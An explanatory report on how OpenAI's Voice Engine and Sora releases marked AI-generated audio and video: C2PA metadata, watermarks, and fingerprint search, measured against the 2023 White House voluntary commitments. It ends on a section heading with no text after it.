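# Provenance measures in OpenAI's Sora and Voice Engine releases

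## What OpenAI promised, and the ways to mark AI-generated media

Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or edited. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would build ways for people to tell when sound or pictures come from AI. The promise is relevant to two later models. Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a recording, and OpenAI previewed it to a small group in March 2024. Sora generates video, and OpenAI opened it to the public in December 2024.

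### The July 2023 commitments

OpenAI's promise was one of eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all agreed to them. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Vice President Harris had met the heads of leading AI labs that May. OpenAI reprinted the full list in *Moving AI governance forward* and credited the White House with coordinating the process.

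The commitments are broadly worded and have no enforcement mechanism, as the law firm WilmerHale noted at the time in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which graded 16 signatories and ranked OpenAI first, adds that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. Without such monitoring, outsiders can do little more than compare the wording of the promise with what a company publishes about its products. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The later rescission of the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments.

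### The fifth commitment, clause by clause

The original text, the fifth item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits the companies to mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A company could therefore use a signed record attached to the file, a watermark, or both. The key term, "robust", is undefined. The text doesn't list the edits a mark has to survive or set a permitted error rate. As WilmerHale observed, the commitment sets no precise standard for watermarking.

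The companies also agreed to develop "tools or APIs" to determine whether a particular piece of content came from their system. (An API lets other software send requests to a system.) The commitment does not specify who can use the tool. A tool that only the company's own staff can run would meet the wording, though it would be hard to square with the stated aim of helping users.

The watermark or record "should include an identifier of the service or model", but need not identify the user. A company's logo would arguably meet this requirement, but a label reading only "AI-generated" would not. Finally, the companies pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated content from content users made themselves. This is the weakest of the four commitments, since a company can keep it even if no framework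 is ever produced.

The commitment as a whole covers only "publicly available systems within scope", so on a plain reading it excludes a preview for a handful of chosen partners. The systems within scope are models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are four language models (GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan) and one image generator (DALL-E 2), but no video or voice models.

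That omission allows two readings. If the comparison is medium by medium, as the separate entry for image generation suggests, then a video generator better than anything public in July 2023 is in scope. If "overall more powerful" means more powerful than GPT-4 in general, a model that only imitates voices would hardly ever qualify. The first reading seems better, because the fifth commitment is about sound and pictures and would otherwise have applied to very little, but the text does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues report that when the second group signed in September 2023, the White House redefined the scope as models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model, rather than the industry's. The new wording still does not specify how to compare a voice model with a chatbot.

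The duty to mark content also applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", with no deadline for developing it. Under a strict reading, a company that has not finished its watermark can release a new generator unmarked and still comply, though it must still develop the watermark eventually.

The commitment also excludes content that people can readily tell from reality, or that a company designed to be recognisable as the work of its AI, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". This exemption obviously covers the preset voices in ChatGPT, a fixed set that OpenAI supplies, but not a custom voice, which the model produces from a recording of a particular person to resemble them. The exemption depends on listeners recognising the preset voices, which someone who has never used the product may not do.

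The companies intended these commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording doesn't specify whose regulations count, which became a practical question once the European Union included a requirement to mark synthetic media in its AI Act.

### C2PA metadata

A company that wants to keep such a promise has roughly four techniques to choose from, all of which depend on something it does when it generates the file. AI detectors, by contrast, guess from the look or sound of a file alone. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, calls such detectors generally less reliable and adds that even a reliable one would not necessarily show which system made the content.

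The most elaborate of the four is a signed record in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that maintains an open standard. Users meet these records under the name Content Credentials. C2PA, in its public explainer, describes a sequence that runs roughly like this:

1. The program that creates the file writes a record of its origin: what tool made it, when, what edits followed, and whether AI did the work.
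2. The program computes a hash of the content and adds it to the record. A hash is a short number that a fixed formula derives from the data, and changing a single pixel gives a different number.
3. The program signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature, checks whether the signer is one it has reason to trust, recomputes the hash from the file in hand and compares it with the one in the record. If everything agrees, the software shows a badge or a summary of the record.

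C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the hash link a hard binding. C2PA also maintains a list of the authorities whose certificates validators should accept. To fake a record from OpenAI, someone would need to get OpenAI's key or find software that skips these checks. NIST, the US standards agency, compares the signature to notarisation in a 2024 report on synthetic content, because it shows that the signer attested to the record, but the signer can still be wrong.

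OpenAI started with C2PA metadata, which it added to DALL-E 3 images in early 2024, according to the company's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024).

Anyone with compatible software can read the record without asking the company that signed it. Most people, though, see images and clips inside someone else's app, and whether they see the record depends on that app. In a Washington Post test reported in the AI Incident Database, YouTube was the only one of eight major platforms to add a warning to an uploaded AI video, and it put the warning in the clip's description. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a test of more than 200 AI-generated images and videos, posted to five platforms that had promised labels. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

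The main weakness of provenance records is that ordinary handling can break or remove them. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a record stays bound to a file only while the file's bytes are unchanged. Re-encoding or resizing a video changes its data, so even if the record survives, it no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file that never had a record. Platforms also often strip metadata on upload, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy. A viewer can therefore conclude almost nothing from a missing record. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) and gives it as the reason for adding a watermark.

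### Visible watermarks

A visible watermark is a logo or line of text that the company's software draws onto a picture, or onto every frame of a video, before handing over the file. Anyone can read it without a tool, and it remains after re-encoding, screenshots and most uploads because it is part of the picture.

A visible mark does not survive cropping unless it sits somewhere hard to crop out. NIST notes that people can easily edit out a mark on a small part of the picture, sometimes by accident. Spreading the mark over more of the frame helps, but it also spoils more of the picture. Visible marks are just as easy to forge, since nothing ties a logo to the company that owns it. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of what they call reversal attacks, in which someone makes real footage pass for synthetic or synthetic footage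 pass for real. The easiest way to do this is to paste an AI company's logo onto a genuine video. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* adds that people who trust a visible mark may never check the signed record, which is much harder to fake.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal in the sound or picture itself, too faint for people to notice. One program, the embedder, changes many pixels or sound samples very slightly, in a pattern that may also carry a short message. Another, the detector, looks for the pattern in a file and produces a score. Developers usually train the two together as neural networks and damage the marked files before the detector sees them, so that the watermark can survive compression and cropping.

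Deciding whether a file is marked requires a threshold for the detector's score. A low threshold catches more degraded copies but also raises more false alarms on files that never had a mark. Researchers therefore fix the false alarm rate and compare how many marked files each method finds. Gowal and colleagues compare image watermarks at a rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms for every million unmarked images. Some detectors have much higher rates. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the variants of TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, and found that the built-in detectors flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images.

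Their remedy is to check the message as well as the presence of a mark. Video Seal, an open watermark for video, carries 256 bits, and compression nearly always corrupts some of them. The checker therefore counts how many bits match the expected message and requires about 65% agreement, a threshold that random bits would reach at most once in a million tries. Message length also limits what the mark can identify. AudioSeal, which performed best for sound in the same tests, carries 16 bits, which allows 65,536 possible messages. That is plenty for the "identifier of the service or model" in the White House text, but far too few to give every clip from a busy service its own number.

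Only someone with the detector can read the mark. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which a small group such as the company's employees can check; restricted ones, which chosen outsiders such as journalists can check; and public ones, which anyone can check. Companies have reason to keep detectors closed, because an attacker with unlimited access can alter a file a little, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. When Gowal and colleagues described Google's system in October 2025, it had marked over ten billion images and video frames, and its verification service was open only to trusted testers.

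Developers design these watermarks to survive ordinary handling, and the good ones mostly do, but deliberate removal is harder to withstand. NIST describes a method that defeats most image watermarks by adding noise until it obscures the watermark, then using another model to clean up the picture. There was less evidence on audio when NIST wrote. Early research suggested that audio watermarks withstand the distortions they were trained on, cope much less well with others, and are not secure against deliberate removal.

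A watermark with enough room can also carry a reference number that points to a stored copy of the C2PA record, so software can recover the record after a platform has stripped it. Young and colleagues recommend using watermarks and C2PA records together rather than either alone.

### Matching against stored outputs

In the remaining technique, the company keeps a copy or a fingerprint of everything its model generates and adds nothing to the file itself. When someone finds a suspicious video, the company computes the video's fingerprint and searches its store for a close match.

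The fingerprint has to stay nearly the same when the content does. An ordinary hash would be useless here because any edit changes it completely. One open system for video, vPDQ, reduces one frame per second to 256 bits that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. In the set-up Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, two frames matched if they differed in at most 31 bits, and the score for a pair of videos was the share of frames with a match.

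Every stored item adds another chance of a false match. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability *p* and the store holds *N* items, a search for an unrelated file yields *N* × *p* false matches on average. With *p* at one in ten million and the 98,985 images in their registry, that is about one false match per hundred searches. A store of ten million items would average one per search. At that strict setting, even the best fingerprint recognised only 75.5% of altered images. When the three researchers tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies, the fingerprints identified more of the audio and the watermarks verified more of the video. Young and colleagues advise having a person review possible matches, and do not consider fingerprints good enough for high-confidence checks by the public.

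Re-encoding and metadata stripping do little harm to this method because it doesn't rely on a mark in the file, but a tight crop or heavy overlay can change the fingerprint too much for it to match the original. NIST mentioned the idea in a 2024 footnote but set it aside because there had been no extensive study of how well it works, how far it scales or how it affects users' privacy. Only the company can run the search unless it gives others access. A private search would count as a tool for determining whether content came from the company's system, but it would not show ordinary viewers anything.

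## Voice Engine, March 2024: an audio watermark and rules for a few partners

Voice Engine takes a text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking, and reads the text aloud in a voice that closely resembles that person's. OpenAI announced the model on March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, but let only selected partners make custom voices with it. OpenAI had begun testing it privately with them in late 2023.

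OpenAI's June follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), explains how the model generates speech. OpenAI trained it on speech paired with transcripts, so it learned which sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. To generate a clip, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result matches how the speaker in a short recording would read the text. Copying another voice takes only another short recording, because the model doesn't have to be retrained for each speaker.

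OpenAI said it was being cautious because of the risk of misuse in an election year. It also said that holding back a wide release was in line with its voluntary commitments, although the fifth commitment, on a plain reading, covers only public systems.

### The partners

OpenAI's announcement mentions "a small group of trusted partners" without a number. A copy of a Verge report, techyes' *Openai voice generation ai model*, puts it at about ten developers. The figure of 100 that appears elsewhere belongs to a plan OpenAI dropped. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI had meant to launch the feature on March 7, 2024, under the name Custom Voices, with 100 developers whose apps offered a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. It postponed the launch and made its announcement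 later that month without opening sign-ups. About ten is therefore the best estimate, though it rests on a single report. OpenAI named five:

- Age of Learning, an education company, generated voice-overs for scripted lessons and, with GPT-4, spoken replies to individual students.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice and accent.
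- Dimagi, which builds software for community health workers, gave them spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
- Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, offered users who cannot speak a natural voice that stays the same across languages.
- The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the health system Lifespan, tried the model with patients who had lost speech through illness. Its doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using the sound from a school project video.

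### Rules for partners

OpenAI's usage policies forbade partners from impersonating another person or organisation without consent or legal right. The "legal right" exception might have allowed some imitation without consent, but the terms of the preview required explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.

The terms also barred developers from building ways for individual users to create their own voices. HeyGen could translate a client's video, for example, but could not offer a page where any visitor could upload a recording and get a cloned voice. This rule probably did more than any other to keep the preview small, because the partners chose which voices to clone.

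Finally, partners had to tell their audience clearly that the voices were AI-generated. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details Voice Engine speech generation AI* (2024) reports that they had to add disclosures to the speech itself. OpenAI's wording is looser, and a written notice beside the player would seem to satisfy it.

OpenAI added "proactive monitoring" of how partners used the model. It did not say whether staff reviewed the texts, the voice samples, the finished audio or only the volume of use.

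These rules bind only the partners who agreed to them, and OpenAI can enforce them by withdrawing access. They don't bind someone who copies a partner's clip, cuts off the spoken notice and forwards the rest. The watermark doesn't prevent this either, but if it survives, a person with the detector can still establish that the clip came from Voice Engine. OpenAI can't tell from the watermark whether the speaker consented and would have to find out from the partner.

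OpenAI proposed two further conditions for any broad release of such technology. The first was voice authentication, which would check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. The software would then verify consent instead of relying on a partner's promise. The second was a "no-go voice list", which would detect and block new voices too similar to those of prominent figures. The list would not protect private people whose voices scammers imitate in calls to relatives.

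### What OpenAI disclosed about the watermark

OpenAI wrote only a few sentences about the watermark in 2024. In March, it listed among its safety measures "watermarking to trace the origin of any audio generated by Voice Engine". In May, it confirmed that it had built audio watermarking into the model. In the same post, it described tamper-resistant watermarking in general as an invisible signal that "aims to be hard to remove". In June, it repeated that it was using watermarking and monitoring to trace and oversee the technology's use.

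OpenAI did not publish the method, the message length, the error rates or any robustness tests in any of these posts. It offered the public no detector, and the posts don't specify who could run the one it had. "Trace the origin" could mean tracing a clip to the model or to a particular partner. Tracing it to a partner would have been easy, since four bits can distinguish sixteen partners.

OpenAI could have disclosed more, as it did for images in the same May post. In internal tests, its image detector correctly identified about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' models. OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply for access to test the detector.

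OpenAI's decision to keep the audio detector private was reasonable, because attackers could have tested against it and, with about ten partners, the public had little need for it. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI didn't publish the error rates, which it could have done without releasing the detector.

### What robustness figures would need to cover

Apps usually compress generated sound before it reaches a listener, using a codec, a program that encodes sound compactly and decodes it at the other end. Newer codecs use neural networks to rebuild the sound. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) warns that existing watermarks added after generation fail under this now routine processing.

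An audio watermark's detection rate means little without the matching false alarm rate. *KeyBound* (2026) set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of clean, unmarked clips caused a false alarm, then passed clips through EnCodec, a neural codec. The detector for the AudioSeal watermark still flagged 85% of marked clips, but it also flagged 58% of unmarked ones. With the threshold corrected for the codec's effect, it flagged only 9% of marked clips.

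The uncorrected detector would be nearly useless in practice. If 100 of 10,000 clips carried the mark, it would flag 85 of them along with 5,742 of the 9,900 unmarked clips, so only about 1.5% of the flagged clips would be marked.

*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports a similar result from a harsher test. After eight passes through EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector wrongly flagged between 45.9% and 75.3% of unmarked speech from three models as watermarked. Three other watermarks had false-positive rates of at most 2.5% under every codec in the study. AudioSeal's threshold also did not carry over to recordings of human speakers. This matters for a voice-cloning tool because a false alarm means dismissing a real recording as fake.

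*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that watermark detection at a fixed 1% false alarm rate varied widely with the codecs used in training, and that reverberation also remained hard for the models. A cloned voice picks up this kind of echo when someone plays it through a loudspeaker and records it again.

Useful figures for Voice Engine would therefore have included both detection and false alarm rates, measured on human and synthetic speech after each common kind of processing. None of the results above measures OpenAI's own watermark, which may have been better or worse. OpenAI also had no standard test to use in 2024. *VoxWatermark* (2026) introduced its benchmark because the field still lacked an open, systematic one for detecting audio watermarks.

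### Did the preset voices carry the mark?

Voice Engine also produced the preset voices in ChatGPT's Voice Mode from September 2023 and in a text-to-speech service for developers from that November. Far more people could use these than the preview, so the watermark's reach depended largely on whether it covered both products.

Taken literally, the March phrase "any audio generated by Voice Engine" includes the preset voices, since OpenAI says in the same post that the model powers them. There was also no obvious technical obstacle to watermarking them. OpenAI made the six voices in its text-to-speech service from 15-second samples by professional actors, much as a partner would make a custom voice.

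The context, however, suggests that the watermark covered only the custom voices. The March phrase and the June sentence on watermarking both come at the end of paragraphs about the partners. In May, OpenAI called Voice Engine "our custom voice model" and said it was in a limited research preview, which fits the custom voices but not a text-to-speech service that developers could already use. When OpenAI started marking audio from ChatGPT and the API in 2026, it presented this as an expansion beyond images and did not mention an earlier mark on the preset voices.

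OpenAI's developer guide *Text to speech* requires customers to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated, but it doesn't mention a watermark. This was still true in August 2026, after OpenAI had begun to mark such audio, so the omission doesn't show whether earlier audio was marked.

The preset voices probably did not carry the 2024 watermark, though the posts are not conclusive. The White House commitment did not require OpenAI to mark ChatGPT's own voices, because it exempts the default voices of AI assistants. If a public detector had existed, anyone could have checked by testing a sentence generated in a preset voice.

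### Custom voices after the preview

Voice Engine was still a preview in May 2025, when BGR reported that only a few partners had access. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the partners were using it for speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and avatars.

OpenAI later sold custom voices as a regular product, on newer models and under the name it had planned for March 2024. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices", but only for eligible customers, who had to arrange access through OpenAI's sales staff.

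By October 2026, according to OpenAI's developer guide, a customer who wanted to copy a voice had to submit two recordings. In the first, the speaker read a fixed sentence stating that they owned the voice and consented to OpenAI making a synthetic version. This recording failed if the speaker departed from the script. The second was the sample for the model to copy, and the system rejected it if the speaker didn't match the one in the first. Each organisation could make at most 20 such voices.

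This comes close to the voice authentication OpenAI proposed in 2024, although the guide doesn't describe a test of whether the consent recording is genuine or mention a no-go list. OpenAI could reply that it proposed the list for a broad release, and that copying voices from recordings is still restricted.

A second route, prompt-to-voice, is open to all API customers and creates a voice from a written description, with no recording. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, and bans children's voices. Its limit of 100 described voices per organisation expressly includes those that an application makes for its own customers, so the ban on letting individual users create voices does not apply to this route.

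OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 require consent before anyone uses prompt-to-voice to reproduce a real person's voice, and they require disclosure to listeners. They also forbid customers from intentionally removing or altering OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and require customers to pass these duties on to their users. The rules OpenAI listed for the 2024 preview did not include a ban on removing such indicators.

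### SynthID and public checks of audio

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from ChatGPT and the API now carried SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, and opened its public verification tool to audio files. For new recordings, this largely resolves the doubt about whether preset voices are watermarked. OpenAI now states on its help page that audio from ChatGPT or the API includes an inaudible watermark, and it makes no exception for preset voices. Coverage still varies by model, export path and file type, and customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure have to ask Microsoft what it watermarks.

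Audio gets only the watermark, while OpenAI's images also get C2PA metadata. If processing destroys the watermark in an audio file, the tool has no second signal to check.

Anyone can upload a clip to OpenAI's verification page, where clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a developer version that accepts clips of up to 60 seconds. A positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the clip, but it does not identify the user or show how much of the clip is synthetic. A negative result proves very little, since the clip may be too short, too heavily edited or too old. Because the tool checks audio only for SynthID, a Voice Engine clip from 2024 would presumably test negative even with its original watermark intact.

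OpenAI still publishes no detection rates for audio. For its text watermark, it reports detection rates from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, at a 1% false alarm rate and before any strengthening. Outsiders can now run their own tests on audio, within strict limits on the number of checks. Newsrooms and researchers can apply for more checks.

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, on what *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) calls a standalone platform. The detector accepts pictures, video and audio. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that it recognises watermarks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao as well as Google's own. Someone with a suspicious voice message can therefore check for several companies' watermarks at once, but will learn nothing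 if the cloning tool didn't add one.

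## Sora, December 2024: visible watermarks, C2PA metadata and a private search tool

Sora generates video from a written description, a still image or an existing clip. OpenAI first showed the model in February 2024 and opened it to the public on December 9, about eight months after the Voice Engine preview. Any adult who paid for ChatGPT could use it, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. With Voice Engine, OpenAI had relied on a few chosen partners to tell listeners that a voice was synthetic. OpenAI couldn't expect the same of the general public, so it marked Sora's videos itself.

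### The launch measures

OpenAI set out its provenance measures in the launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), and in the *Sora System Card* (2024), a longer account of the model's risks and safeguards:

- C2PA metadata on every video, identifying it as Sora's work.
- An animated visible watermark, which OpenAI added by default.
- An internal search tool, with which the company's Intelligence & Investigation team could "assess with high confidence" whether a video came from Sora.

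OpenAI called these safeguards imperfect and disclosed little about the search tool. In the launch post, it said only that the tool uses "technical attributes of generations". In the system card, OpenAI lists fingerprinting among its provenance methods and plans to research "reverse embedding search". An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture or video, so that similar content gets similar numbers. The tool therefore probably compares a suspicious video with stored fingerprints or embeddings of Sora's output, though OpenAI didn't confirm this.

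OpenAI also gave no error rates for the search tool, although it published them for other safeguards in the same document. Its filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the violating examples in a test of about 500 synthetic prompts, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were violations. Without similar figures for the search tool, nobody outside the company can judge what "high confidence" means. OpenAI said it hoped to test the tool with research organisations and NGOs, but ten months later the tool was still for internal use only.

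### Why OpenAI relied on provenance

OpenAI tried to block some videos, including child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and limited uploads of real people to a small pilot group. But many harmful uses of a realistic video depend on what someone later claims about it. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which a filmmaker could use legitimately and someone else could present as a real current event. A filter that checks the prompt and the finished video would allow both uses, because the deception is in a caption added later.

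OpenAI concluded that preventing every misuse of this kind was neither practical nor advisable. But viewers can use information about a video's origin to recognize a false caption wherever the video ends up. Of the four categories of serious risk that OpenAI tracked, it judged that Sora might be dangerous only in persuasion. It also judged that how persuasive a video is may depend on whether viewers know it is AI-generated.

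This is a good argument for marking videos, but only if the information reaches the people who see the false caption. It also doesn't apply to harms that don't depend on deceiving viewers. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when labeled, which is a reason to block such videos instead of marking them.

### The exception for paying users

Before the launch, OpenAI gathered feedback from more than 300 early users in over 60 countries. Some were artists, who explained how a visible watermark limited their work. For example, a moving logo makes a shot nearly useless in a film or advertisement. OpenAI therefore let paying users download videos without the visible watermark, but still embedded C2PA metadata.

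At launch, that exception almost certainly covered only Pro, the $200-a-month plan. Taken literally, it covered every Sora user, since Sora launched only on two paid plans, Pro and the $20-a-month Plus. But BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* lists "download without watermark" as a benefit of Pro and not of Plus, and TechRadar's *Sora AI video generation is here* says Plus subscribers could not remove the watermark.

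TechRadar's *OpenAI Sora officially launches to change AI video* suggests that Pro videos had no watermark, while BGR's list suggests that subscribers could choose whether to include one when they downloaded a file. The second account fits better with OpenAI's statement that it added the watermark "by default".

The $200 price kept most casual users away from unmarked downloads, but it is a small expense for an organised fraud or disinformation campaign. Pro subscribers could also make clips of up to 20 seconds at 1080p, while BGR and TechRadar give the Plus limits as five seconds and 720p. Users could therefore download the longest and sharpest videos without a logo.

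### What happens to a clip after upload

Suppose a Plus subscriber and a Pro subscriber each download the same five-second clip of a protest, the first with the visible watermark and the second without it. Both post it to a social platform that re-encodes uploads and discards their metadata. Someone then shares each copy with a caption claiming the protest happened yesterday.

| Signal | Plus copy after upload | Pro copy after upload | Who can read it |
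|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Still in the picture | Never present | Any viewer |
| C2PA metadata | Gone | Gone | Nobody, though anyone with compatible software could read it in the original file |
| Internal search tool | Probably finds a match | Probably finds a match | OpenAI's investigators |

Even a preserved C2PA record would no longer match the re-encoded file, but the platform could read the record when the file arrives and add its own label. If it doesn't, people who see the Pro copy have no sign that the protest is synthetic. OpenAI's investigators might still identify it, but someone would first have to bring it to them, and they would have to publish the result.

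Of these signals, only the visible watermark both survives the upload and reaches ordinary viewers, and OpenAI let Pro subscribers leave it out.

### What OpenAI claimed for Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, and a social app built around it. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), all outputs carried a visible watermark "at launch" and embedded C2PA metadata. The exception for Pro subscribers had apparently gone. OpenAI said its internal search tool, which now covered sound as well as pictures, could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but it again published no figures.

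In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised the measures only for "First-party" products, meaning its own website and app. Within a week, on October 6 according to TechInformed, it released Sora 2 to developers through its API. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported later that month that the developer version added neither the visible watermark nor C2PA metadata.

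Few readers of OpenAI's launch post would have understood "every video generated with Sora" to exclude videos that the same model made for developers, though OpenAI could reply that "Sora" there meant the app and website. There is an obvious commercial reason to leave a Sora logo off a developer's product, but it doesn't explain the missing C2PA metadata, which viewers don't see.

OpenAI's own products also soon stopped putting the visible watermark on every video. The Washington Post reported in October, citing company documentation, that Pro users could download some videos without it. By March 23, 2026, OpenAI had changed its public wording. It wrote in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that "many outputs" carried moving watermarks, which now included the creator's name. But the same passage still began by claiming that every video had both visible and invisible signals. The two statements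 conflict unless OpenAI counted something other than a watermark as a visible signal.

OpenAI said that videos made from photographs of real people would always have watermarks when users shared them. Such videos can do the most direct harm to an identifiable person, so it was sensible to allow no exceptions for them.

### Did every Sora 2 video carry C2PA metadata?

One Sora user checked OpenAI's metadata claim and posted the results on an online forum. The user downloaded videos from the Sora 2 website on a Windows computer and examined them with the official Content Credentials verification site and C2PA's command-line program. The user found C2PA metadata in the videos without a visible watermark, which only Pro subscribers could download, but none in the watermarked videos.

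If that was the general pattern, most people's downloads carried a logo but no C2PA metadata, even though OpenAI had said that all Sora videos embedded it. Cropping out the logo would then leave a file with neither. The tester didn't consider this very dangerous, because such a crop would remove much of the picture and free websites already erase C2PA metadata.

One person ran the test, using only the web version, and didn't report how many videos it covered. They also said they were not an expert in security or cryptography. The Washington Post, by contrast, confirmed that its own Sora clip contained Content Credentials, with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". It didn't specify whether the clip had a visible watermark or which plan it came from.

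A journalist's quick test in early 2026 suggests another possible explanation. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Sora's download button preserved the metadata, while right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without any. The way a user saved the video may have mattered more than the logo. OpenAI may also have changed its software between the two tests.

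Nobody appears to have repeated the forum user's comparison of marked and unmarked downloads, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to it, so the exact pattern is uncertain. But in both tests, a person could save a video from Sora's own website without C2PA metadata, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that all videos carry it.

Axios reported in *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) that people were also removing the visible watermark, and that tutorials for doing so appeared online within a week of the launch.

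OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, was little help in checking suspicious videos. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a media analysis company, made 20 Sora videos based on false claims and showed them to three chatbots. ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% of them as AI-generated without the visible watermark and 7.5% with it. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT also wrongly told The Decoder's journalist that a clip with intact C2PA metadata had none. Detecting AI video by eye is difficult, but reading signed metadata is a routine software check, and OpenAI could have given ChatGPT a tool for it.

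### How platforms handled the metadata

The Washington Post tested eight platforms in October 2025 by posting its Sora clip on each with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the Content Credentials or let users see them. Even YouTube's notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI.

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn respectively, sit on the C2PA steering committee. The Post used a single clip, so its test can't show how consistently each platform behaved. In a larger audit that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms with AI-generated images and videos made with several companies' tools. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third.

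By March 2026, the results for OpenAI's content had improved. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that in Indicator's second audit LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Those labels probably depended on C2PA metadata. If so, OpenAI's videos generally carried it by then, at least when the auditor downloaded them. Even so, a platform can read the metadata on upload, add its own label and then discard the metadata, so that viewers have to trust the platform.

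Instagram did much worse overall, and IPTC offers a technical explanation. OpenAI uses the C2PA record to state that a file is AI-generated, but Instagram seems to look for that statement only in an ordinary metadata field, where Meta's own image generator puts it. IPTC recommends that AI companies include it in both places. OpenAI could have done this without waiting for Instagram to support C2PA, although the ordinary field has no signature to protect it from forgery.

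### The closure of Sora

On March 24, 2026, one day after publishing its revised safety claims, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The product used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app shut down on April 26. OpenAI gave September 24 as the closing date for the API in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

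Sora may return under another owner. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October 2026. According to the summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes AI tools for film production. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former head of research. They had not agreed terms with OpenAI, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

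There is no good evidence that Sora's videos ever received an invisible watermark. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI embedded "invisible authenticity markers" and had a private detector for them, but this goes further than OpenAI did. The company described invisible "provenance signals", which could mean C2PA metadata, and search tools that trace videos back to Sora. When OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026, the earlier watermarks it mentioned were the visible one in Sora and the audio one in Voice Engine. It later extended SynthID to audio but didn't announce an equivalent for video.

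OpenAI did not open its public verification tool to video. In summer 2026, it listed only images and audio as supported, though it said it aimed to add provenance signals to every kind of content. Someone who has an original Sora file with its C2PA metadata intact can still check it on the Content Credentials site. OpenAI's internal search is the only way to check copies that have lost both the metadata and the logo.

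Even the search tool may not last. OpenAI says it will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora once any final period for exporting videos has passed. It doesn't say whether this includes the fingerprints or other records the tool needs. If it does, OpenAI will lose its own means of recognising Sora videos already in circulation.

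## How the two releases were judged against the White House commitment

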